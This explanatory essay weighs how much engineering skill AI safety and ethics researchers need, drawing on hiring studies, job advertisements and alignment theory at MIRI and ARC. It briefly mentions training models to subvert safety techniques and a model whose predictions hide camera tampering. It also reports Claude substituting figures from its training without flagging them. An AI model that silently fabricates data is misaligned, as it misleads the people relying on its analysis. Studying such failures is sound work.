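# Whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers need engineering skill, and what their training produces

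## What engineering skill means, and how it could be needed

AI safety and AI ethics researchers study how artificial intelligence can do damage and how people might prevent it. Both fields draw on computer science, mathematics, philosophy, law and the social sciences. People inside and outside the fields disagree about how much engineering these researchers need to know.

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing severe harm, especially through loss of control or misuse. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists one sample project in which researchers train language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well they do. Researchers on such a project spend their days writing scripts, watching training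 runs and reading the models' output.

AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, rights and social harm in how AI is made and used. Their main venues include the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and third parties to examine how long-running fairness programmes in lending work in practice. Researchers on this kind of study spend their days preparing questions, holding interviews and working through transcripts.

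Neither example represents its whole field. Some safety researchers do alignment theory, which uses mathematics and conceptual argument and involves no experiments on models. Others work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that control AI. In AI ethics, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed the decisions of one vendor's hiring algorithm across many employers, separately for each of 1,746 positions, which is too much work to do by hand. The organisers of FAccT invite work on audits and system building for their 2027 meeting, as well as on legal doctrine, moral philosophy and history.

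Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between AI safety and AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They observe that safety researchers often use the term more narrowly. Anyone who counts researchers in each field has to choose definitions first. In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) gave a language model a definition of each field and had it sort conference papers accordingly. Silva treats those definitions as the main design decision of the analysis. Different definitions may change the share of safety researchers who can't code.

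In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe critics who dismiss ethics research as concerned with "non-technical" problems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out a milder complaint, that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for an engineer to act on. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) summarise roughly the opposite criticism of safety researchers, that a technology-centred outlook led them to neglect complex effects on society.

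Strictly speaking, these complaints are about the problems people choose and the advice they give, not about their skill. A superb programmer can study a non-technical problem, and someone who has never written code can give very specific advice. Even if these people's work is not technical, the claim that they could not build the thing they criticise needs separate evidence.

### Four abilities that go by one name

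Engineering skill is the ability to build, run and debug working software, including machine-learning systems. It includes programming, but also getting software to work on real machines with real data. Technical knowledge is broader, because a person can know a great deal about AI systems without ever having built one. Machine-learning engineering is the part of engineering skill used to train, modify, run and measure machine-learning models.

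People who call a researcher "technical" may mean any of four abilities. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and someone suspects it rejects too many older people.

- **Understanding how a model works.** A lawyer on the case may know that the model learned its pattern from past hiring decisions, so that it can pick up an old prejudice even if nobody typed in a rule about age. That is enough to ask the company some awkward questions, and it takes no programming.
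- **Reading code.** An auditor opens the script that calculates rejection rates and notices that it drops every applicant who left the date of birth blank.
- **Writing software.** Somebody has to produce that script in the first place, and repair it when it crashes on the ten-thousandth application.
- **Training or modifying large models.** If the screening tool runs on a big language model, changing its behaviour may mean adjusting billions of numerical weights. The largest models do not fit into the memory of a single machine, so the engineer must spread the work over many, and any of them can fail.

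Writing software and training models are engineering skills in the full sense. Reading code is part of engineering skill, while understanding a model is technical knowledge.

Employers separate these abilities. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement for its Model Transparency team, the British government's AI Security Institute asks scientists to read research critically and to write research code, which has to work well enough to answer a question. It asks engineers for production-quality code, which other people must be able to rely on. It lists experience with models of roughly 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable weights) as a welcome extra for engineers only.

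Training a model and explaining its behaviour are also separate abilities, though less obviously so. A programmer with a good software library can retrain a small model in an afternoon with little idea why it now behaves differently, while a mathematician who has never trained one may be able to explain exactly why. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little human help, have also made it easier to produce code without being able to check it. The AI Security Institute wants applicants for both jobs to be able to direct such agents and verify what they produce.

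### Scientists, engineers and research taste

Large laboratories often divide research staff into research engineers, hired mainly to build and run experiments, and research scientists, hired mainly to choose and interpret them. Chip Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a chapter of advice for job applicants, adds that scientists, unlike engineers, typically need a doctorate or first-author papers at leading conferences to be hired.

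The roles of scientist and engineer overlap in practice. The AI Security Institute asks applicants which role they lean towards and says it will consider people anywhere in between. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that their safety team at Google DeepMind thinks of everyone as a "member of technical staff", with some people more like engineers and others more like scientists. Huyen goes further and says research scientists should be engineers first. The title "scientist" is therefore poor evidence that a person cannot build software, and scientists at the AI Security Institute must write the code for their own experiments.

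Scientists are supposed to bring research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Suppose a team has a month and two candidate experiments, one of which would give the same result whether the team's hypothesis is true or false. A person with taste notices this before the team uses up the month. Taste is harder to learn than programming, partly because a badly chosen question may look fine for half a year, whereas a broken script crashes within minutes.

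The mix of taste and engineering skill a researcher needs can depend on their role in a team. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes programming as central to all empirical safety research, which involves experiments on actual models. But it says that people who lead this research need less programming and more taste and theoretical understanding than the people who carry it out, who have to be very good at software engineering.

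### Three meanings of "need"

"AI safety researchers need engineering skill" can mean that every researcher needs it, that every team needs someone who has it, or that the field needs enough people who have it. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A hypothetical team of four wants to know whether a city's housing chatbot gives worse advice to tenants who write in dialect. A linguist writes 500 questions, each in a standard and a dialect version. A housing lawyer decides which answers are legally wrong. An interviewer asks tenants what they did with the advice they got. The engineer builds software that sends each of the 1,000 messages 20 times, because the chatbot's answers vary, and stores the 20,000 replies. She also trains a small model to grade the replies the lawyer has no time for, and checks how often its grades match the lawyer's.

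Without the engineer, the linguist, the lawyer and the interviewer could type in only a few dozen questions by hand, which is probably too few to tell a modest difference from chance. They do their own parts properly without engineering skill. In a field made up of teams like this one, every team would need someone with engineering skill, but not every researcher would need it.

A team with only one engineer can miss errors in that engineer's code. Suppose the software cuts off every reply after 200 words, and dialect questions happen to draw longer replies. The lawyer will mark the truncated replies as incomplete, the team will report a bias that may not exist, and only the engineer is well placed to find the mistake. A second person who can read code would probably catch it, and so might the lawyer, by looking at a handful of raw replies. The example therefore supports expecting researchers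 to know enough to check each other's work, but not expecting all of them to code.

The claim about the field concerns the supply of engineers. If fifty teams each need an engineer, but there are only thirty engineers and teams cannot share them, twenty teams are stuck, even though every researcher has the skills their own task requires. A field could also have plenty of engineers while many of its teams had none, because some projects, such as an interview study of lenders, may not need one.

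Each claim also takes different evidence to refute. One person who does good research without engineering skill would refute "every researcher needs it", and one productive team without an engineer would refute "every team needs someone". No single case can settle whether the field has enough engineering skill, so someone would have to count unfilled posts and stalled projects.

### What the evidence can show

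Direct measurements of engineering skill are scarce, so most arguments rest on stand-ins.

A coding test is the most direct measure of engineering skill. The candidate writes a program, and the examiner checks whether it works. The score shows what the candidate could do on those tasks, on that day, with the tools allowed. A test that permits coding agents therefore measures something different from one that forbids them. The score does not show whether the candidate can find a fault in a year-old research codebase, or whether the job requires the skills tested. There is little public evidence of this kind, but direct coding scores exist for one fellowship, MATS (a fellowship is a funded period of supervised research, usually a few months long, meant to bring people into a field).

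Supervisors' ratings cover what a short test leaves out, since a supervisor watches someone work for weeks or months. But the ratings also reflect diligence, luck with the project and how well the two people got on, and one supervisor may call "excellent" what another would call "good". Unless the supervisor scored engineering separately, a high rating could just as well reflect research taste as engineering skill.

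Degrees are easy to count but are weak evidence of present ability. A computer science degree shows that a person once passed certain courses, some of which may have been mostly proofs. Many competent programmers studied physics or have no degree. Anthropic tells applicants that they need no formal credentials, but the same page asks for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, which implies that the degree is a proxy for ability.

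Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to divide papers between the two fields. This is a sensible way to map who writes about what, but it doesn't show which of five co-authors wrote the code, or whether a sociologist on the list could have. The publication record is also uneven. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety and that much new safety research appears as preprints and blog posts, so they had to collect papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Someone else would have collected a somewhat different set of papers, and so defined the field somewhat differently.

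A job advertisement shows what an employer says it wants. It is weaker evidence of what the work requires, and no evidence of what the people hired can do. Employers often list more than they expect to find. Anthropic says candidates need not have every skill the job involves, and the AI Security Institute urges people who are unsure whether they qualify to apply anyway.

Finally, surveys of alumni can show where former students of a course or fellowship work and what they believe they learned, which may differ from what they actually learned. Someone who reports feeling much more confident at programming may have improved a lot, or may have started from very little. The people who answer are also rarely a representative sample of all participants.

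### Selection effects

That last problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when a study measures only people who passed a filter or chose to answer. If a fellowship admits only applicants who pass a hard coding test, its fellows will code well, but this doesn't show that the fellowship taught them to, or that safety researchers in general code well.

A filter can also create a pattern that doesn't exist among the applicants. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants from 0 to 10 on both coding and past research, and admits everyone whose total is at least 14. Suppose also that the two scores are unrelated among applicants. An admitted fellow with 5 for coding must have at least 9 for research, while one with 10 for coding needs only 4. Someone who studies only the fellows will find that the weaker coders are, on average, the better researchers, and might conclude that coding gets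 in the way of research, even though the admission rule produced the whole pattern.

Filters also hide real patterns. If every fellow scores 9 or 10 for coding, differences in coding skill can hardly explain why some fellows do better than others, even if someone who scored 3 would have done badly.

Volunteers select themselves, which can skew a sample in much the same way as selection by an examiner. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about research with human participants, then interviewed 17 of them. They warn that those who agreed to an interview were probably already involved in such research. A survey of alumni about programming could easily have the same problem, because those who now write software for a living have more success to report and may be quicker to reply. A response rate helps a reader judge how large the distortion might be. Data on the people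 who did not reply, or whom the fellowship turned away, would help far more, but organisations seldom publish it.

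## What AI safety organisations have asked for when hiring

On 23 November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on two web forums that many AI safety researchers read. Jones wrote that Anthropic would have liked more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of very good engineers was holding back its safety work. Jones had heard the same from several other safety organisations.

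Jones's argument begins with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020 and that did surprisingly well at a broad range of tasks. Jones argued that GPT-3 might already have some of the faults of more dangerous future systems, and that fixing them in GPT-3 might help to fix them later. Jones did not claim that GPT-3 was itself a threat to humanity. Models like GPT-3 let safety researchers run experiments, whereas before they could only predict what would go wrong.

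Those experiments needed custom software, and Jones estimated that the projects ran to hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. In an older kind of laboratory, a researcher might write a rough prototype for engineers to tidy up, but at this scale even the prototype took serious engineering. Few people in AI safety had learned to do such work before around 2020, as Anthropic found when it tried to recruit.

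Jones could see the size of Anthropic's code and the trouble with hiring at first hand. But in 2021 it was a guess that experiments on GPT-3 would teach anyone much about far stronger systems, and Jones called it only "plausible". If the guess had been wrong, Anthropic would still have been short of engineers, but hiring them would have done less for safety. The argument also covers only empirical safety research, and Jones wrote that experiments should never be the whole of the field. It doesn't show that a lawyer or a mathematician in AI safety has to code.

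Jones went further about Anthropic itself, saying it had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers. One of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call each other, while some of its purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models learned. These are anecdotes from one young company, but they suggest that a researcher who could not build software would have struggled there.

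Jones was also recruiting. Six days after the post appeared, Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, described it to a mailing list for women in machine learning as a "long-form pitch for the role". An employer has a motive to make the shortage sound dire, but less motive to misdescribe the job, because unsuitable applicants waste its time. The post is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's work involved in 2021 than of how badly the whole field lacked engineers.

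### A test for would-be applicants

Jones suggested that readers judge themselves by whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. These libraries, such as PyTorch, are shared code that researchers use to build and train models. Outsiders can propose a change, known as a pull request, which the library's maintainers check before accepting. Jones reasoned that anyone who could get a pull request into PyTorch could probably do the same with Anthropic's internal code, and contributing to that code was close to what Jones and colleagues did all day.

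Jones asked readers only to imagine doing this, so their answers measure confidence as much as skill. Actually doing it would be unusually good evidence of engineering skill, since a person would have to find their way around a large, unfamiliar codebase and produce work that satisfied strangers.

One commenter pointed out that proposing a useful change to a library requires knowing it well enough to see what it lacks, so a strong programmer who had never used PyTorch might fail for that reason alone. The commenter suggested that safety organisations publish some difficult practice problems instead. Another objected that Jones kept using "great" without defining it, and that there were other ways to be a great engineer. Jones replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because several engineers in AI safety, Jones included, had tried to define great software engineering and had focused on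 details at the expense of the overall picture.

A third commenter was puzzled by the shortage, because most people interested in such causes at meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones thought that many of them did not know Anthropic wanted them, and that others lacked experience with numerical software or with systems that run on many machines. Most engineers also fell short of the "very, very good" standard Anthropic was looking for.

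Replying to a software developer who knew nothing about machine learning, Jones estimated that someone comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time study before a lack of machine learning knowledge stopped being the obstacle to getting hired. Jones therefore treated machine learning as something a good engineer could learn fairly quickly, but engineering skill as something Anthropic needed people to have already. Every engineer then at the company had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety.

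### What employers wanted in early 2024

In 2025 another reader asked Jones for an update. The closest thing to one comes from the MATS fellowship, which has twice interviewed employers about whom they need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of that year with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. ("yams" is a pseudonym, and this Jones is Carson Jones of MATS.) They promised the interviewees anonymity and published what they took to be the consensus.

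They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experimental work and choose experiments based on original ideas rather than on what others are doing. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do more good by managing people and projects or by communicating. All three types face some technical demands, but none is simply an engineer. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and even Amplifiers in non-technical jobs often have some technical experience.

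The interviews produced this ranking of needs:

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

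The large companies had a backlog of experiments that nobody had time to run. A small organisation usually forms around one Connector's idea, and then needs people to test that idea rather than a second Connector with a different one. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. As organisations approached about 20 people, they found they needed a manager.

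The large companies required very strong software skills for virtually every role, because many developers would struggle to work in such large codebases. This agrees with what Andy Jones had written. But the ranking can't show whether demand for engineers rose or fell after 2021, because the categories changed. Jones had asked for engineers, while the MATS team asked mostly about Iterators, experimenters with varying engineering skill.

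A member of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models disputed part of the ranking in the comments. The commenter said that the team's most important vacancy was for managers, and that research engineers mattered more to it than the MATS report implied. One of its recent papers, the commenter said, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. yams replied that each manager lets a team take on five to ten more Iterators, so a team can want a manager most urgently and still need many more Iterators. yams added that research engineers were much like Iterators.

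Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This seems right, because an organisation that already has a research direction will ask for people to pursue it. Interviews with such organisations would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the field as a whole is short of good directions.

### What had changed by the end of 2025

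For the second study, by MATS Research, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He describes the result as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field.

By then, organisations complained mainly that they had too few experienced researchers to supervise the many talented junior people who wanted to enter the field. One senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Employers therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision, and they trusted a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate more than degrees, interviews or publications.

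Teichman also found that the largest AI companies separated safety research from production work. Researchers explore new methods, and production engineers build them into the models that customers use. The engineers might have to reduce harmful answers, for example, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes senior software engineering skill, usually from years in industry, and the companies tend to give it to engineers they already employ. This division differs from the one between research and engineering, which Jones had said Anthropic did not make, because people who explore new methods may still do a lot of engineering. It limits what a fellowship can offer, since nobody outside these companies can practise the production work.

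Several interviewees' teams had begun to hand whole features to coding agents, and the study reports that senior engineers used the agents far better than junior ones. Experienced engineers could recognise badly designed code and have the agent correct it, while juniors often accepted it and someone later had to rewrite it. This difference is plausible, but nobody in the study measured it. The evidence comes from team leads, founders and hiring managers, who may be inclined to value experience, and it concerns the agents of late 2025.

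The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with research taste. Iterators were still in demand at the time of the interviews, but most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. They still wanted engineering skill. The skills they found lacking included the ability to learn a large production codebase quickly and a sense of how to write code to suit how long it has to last.

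It is hard to say how far to trust these forecasts. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS answered that it had not done so formally. The people interviewed in 2024 had also disagreed about future needs. MATS mostly trains newcomers, so it has an interest in what the study finds. A shortage of senior people does not especially suit that interest, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. The study's claim that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring suits it better.

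### Are senior people really so scarce?

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed and got much the same answer from them. They wanted people who can take responsibility for a piece of work and lead it without close supervision, and who care about the risks. The engineer BlueDot describes as an example has shipped good code in a demanding workplace, can make sound design decisions about complex systems, and can help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. The managers worked at organisations with fewer than 50 staff, so the demand for experience isn't confined to big companies. But BlueDot's account is short, its profiles are composites, and it ends with an advertisement for a BlueDot course.

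The 38 organisation leaders surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) had most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Engineers are not on the list, which differs greatly from what Jones reported in 2021, but they may still have been needed in large numbers and been fairly easy to find. A later career guide, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, likewise names senior managers and operations staff as the people that growing organisations struggle to hire. Most of these are Amplifiers in the terms of the first MATS study.

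The sources agree partly because they are few and closely connected. Weronika Zurek warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, that most of the review rests on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, who was involved in both interview studies.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals who were trying to move into the field and 7 with heads of organisations and recruiters. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, yet posts stayed open for months. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Interviewers sometimes looked for familiarity with the AI safety community when the job called for professional skill, and some candidates could not tell what employers wanted.

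Most of these candidates came from fields such as policy, law, operations and communications, and many had volunteered after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they do not show how many senior engineers are available. But their experience suggests that when organisations say they cannot find senior people, they sometimes mean senior people who already know the field, or are even bad at recognising senior candidates. Such a shortage calls for better hiring as well as more training.

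### Engineers in the job market of 2026

Job advertisements give a broader view than interviews. 80,000 Hours tags each vacancy on its job board with the main skills it calls for. Zurek (2026) counted the tags on AI safety and security vacancies from the three years to March 2026 in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. Software engineering appears on 20.7% of the vacancies, behind research (43%) and policy (24.4%). The share tagged with software engineering is 39.2% at large AI companies, 33% at the AI Security Institute, and 2.9% among leadership posts.

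In Zurek's counts, 46% of the AI companies' vacancies with the research tag also have the software engineering tag, compared with 38% at the AI Security Institute, 21% at non-governmental organisations and 12% at universities. The true shares are probably higher, because the tags record only the most important skills and may omit programming that a research job involves. The research tag also covers research on law and policy. Even with those allowances, whether a safety researcher needs engineering skill seems to depend a good deal on the employer.

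Anthropic was still looking for engineers in 2026, but it had to change how it tested them. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes a test for the engineers who make Anthropic's models run efficiently on specialised chips. Candidates had to speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people took the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them, including several straight from undergraduate degrees who became some of its best engineers. Then a new Claude model matched the best human score within the two-hour limit, so Hume replaced the test with unusual programming puzzles that the model could not yet solve.

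Hume is one of the few employers to have measured engineering skill directly and reported how the people it hired performed. Its results cast some doubt on the idea that only long experience counts. But Hume's engineers build and run models, most are not safety researchers, and Hume gives only a few examples of how scores related to later performance.

Other evidence from Anthropic fits the interviews better. In a podcast recorded on 17 June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark said that the company was hiring more senior people than before, because AI systems multiply the value of their ideas (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, edited transcript). It was also hiring people at the very start of their careers who had grown up with the tools, though some teams took on slightly fewer of them. Clark said something similar to the magazine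 *Reason*. The Decoder reported those remarks under the headline *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, which goes well beyond what he said on the podcast.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said on the same podcast that the company's tests for economists used to have candidates download data and run the analysis themselves, but now assess whether they can direct a model and catch its mistakes. In his own work, Claude could not get data from before 2019 and filled in figures from its training without flagging the substitution. Someone who had never done such an analysis might not have noticed. The test has moved from writing code towards checking it, which is still part of engineering skill.

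There is less evidence that employers are asking for research taste in their advertisements. In May 2026 OpenAI offered up to $445,000 a year for a safety researcher and said it was especially important for the person to be "tasteful and strategic", as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. This wording fits what the MATS interviews would suggest, but it comes from one advertisement, and the job also involves defending models against corrupted training data and building tools for interpreting their reasoning.

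### Governance posts

In AI governance, by contrast, the main gap Teichman's interviewees named was knowledge of government, preferably from having worked in it. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought people learn much of this only on the job, such as when to push a proposal and how to work with politicians who disagree. They also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts in meetings and memos. Teichman held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and the 2024 study left governance organisations out of its ranking because it had too little data on them.

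The little other evidence there is also suggests that policy and government experience is useful. BlueDot's model policy lead has worked directly with government and has a network there. The leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey thought that one to three years of policy experience was enough to be useful, and 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* recommends government experience even when it is unrelated to AI. Employers do not always act on this. Under *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety.

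Zurek found almost no public information about what governance organisations need. Some unpublished data suggested demand for people with both policy experience and technical understanding, which is mostly a matter of technical knowledge rather than engineering skill.

Some governance research does need software. Clark had planned to hire both engineers and legal scholars for a new Anthropic team on AI and the rule of law. In 2026 he decided to hire only the legal scholars, because Claude could do much of the engineering for them.

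## Alignment theory at MIRI and ARC: research that rests on mathematics

Andy Jones argued in 2021 for engineers in AI safety, but he did not extend the argument to alignment theory, so that field is the best place to look for safety researchers who need no engineering skill. Two of its best-known groups are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), both nonprofits with roots in Berkeley, California.

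MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014, believing that theoretical work done then would make it easier to design safe smarter-than-human systems later (*MIRI posts its technical research agenda*). Its researchers studied, for example, how a system should reason about a larger world that contains it. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He gave infinity as an example. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and by 20 he had learned the concepts mathematicians had worked out to resolve this.

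Many of MIRI's staff came from physics, and the programmers among them tended to like formal logic and probability theory. ARC, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has a similar mix. *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page for applicants to the MATS fellowship, lists mentors trained in set theory, computational complexity, statistical physics and statistical learning theory. These degrees are weak evidence of whether the mentors can build software. Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton both worked on language models at OpenAI before ARC.

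### Logical induction, a result without software

Probability theory deals well with ignorance about the world, such as whether a hidden coin landed heads, but badly with ignorance about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. Probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must be equally sure of that.

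Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, all then at MIRI, proposed in *Logical Induction* (2016) treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%, and the reasoner has to buy or sell at that price. Each day, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of statements proved from some axioms.

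Traders try to make money from the reasoner's mistakes. A trader here is any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

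Suppose the reasoner prices every statement of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. About a tenth of these statements are true, so a trader who sells one share in each collects 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, making 20 cents a share. The trader can limit its losses and keep making money forever by risking only a little of its money at a time. A logical inductor therefore can't keep its price at 30 cents. Unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents, the answer that ordinary probability theory ruled out.

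The same kind of argument shows that a logical inductor's price for any statement converges to a single value. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, sketches the proof. If the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep profiting by buying at 40 and selling at 60, without knowing whether the statement was true.

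"Logical Induction" proves as its main theorem that logical inductors exist. For any theorem prover of this kind, the paper gives an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. In outline, the algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders, limits what each can lose, merges them into one large trader, and sets each day's prices so that the large trader can gain almost nothing. The authors also collected 12 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow.

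None of this work required writing a program. The algorithm matters because it proves that such a reasoner is possible. Running it would have added little, since many of the theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said the work involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the work the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

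If logical induction counts as AI safety research, it refutes the claim that every safety researcher needs engineering skill, because the work did not require it. The paper does not show whether its five authors could program, but the argument does not depend on that.

### MIRI recruits engineers

A year after the paper, MIRI began projects that relied much more on programming. Soares explained that its researchers wanted to build software to test their intuitions quickly and repeatedly. One aim was to find a new basis for machine learning that was designed from the start to be transparent. It would replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic.

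MIRI also thought engineers would let it grow. Previously it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician whose research taste closely matched its own. Now it believed it could also make progress with excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Like Anthropic three years later, it put engineering skill first. It wanted people as capable as a very good programmer at Google, but did not require a doctorate, research experience or knowledge of machine learning. In November 2018 it announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, though his own research was independent of the new projects (MIRI 2018).

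Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the programme's other leading researcher, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. It had moved too slowly for a field they believed had a deadline. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved to new experiments. The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year was two new mathematical frameworks, one for describing agents and one for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis a reasoner can consider.

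Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the work, in the difficulty of the problem or in the underlying theory, so it is unclear whether the engineers helped. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private. The episode shows only two things about engineering: a group of theorists came to want it, and it was not enough to make the work succeed.

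MIRI has since changed its main activity. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, donations once paid for alignment research and more recently for governance work and a book. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to help others warn the public about superintelligence and to work out how governments could halt its development. Its 2026 output includes a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's attitude to global AI governance, both listed on MIRI's updates page.

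### ARC and the return of experiments

ARC still does theory. One of its early problems concerned a model that helps guard a bank by predicting what the cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even though its internal state somehow reflects the burglary. ARC wanted a way to get such information out of the model. A statistical physicist who later spent two weeks at ARC found that the idea made philosophical sense but had trouble thinking of experiments to test it on existing models (*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, 2025).

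ARC did run experiments on a related problem, estimating how often a model will produce a very rare output. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, describes tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that examined the model's internals did better than simple random sampling, but worse than sophisticated methods that treated the model as a black box. The team then went back to theory, using simpler networks.

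In 2025 ARC set a more definite goal for the theory, which was to predict a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an idealised example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent things all go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it just by running the system would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results.

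Before this, according to the same post, ARC had no particular benchmark for its progress. Now it could check a method by proof or experiment, and the next major result needed both. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concerns simple networks with random weights. Estimating a network's average output to within an error of ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. For a network n units wide with a fixed number of layers, the total work grows as n²/ε². ARC's algorithm never runs the network, and its work grows only as n/ε².

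The theorem guarantees that the algorithm beats sampling once the network is wide enough, but not at any particular width. So the researchers wrote code to test it on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers. Their best algorithms beat sampling over a huge range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often took longer to run, because the researchers had made no serious attempt to tune the code to the hardware. A good engineer could probably reduce the difference in running time.

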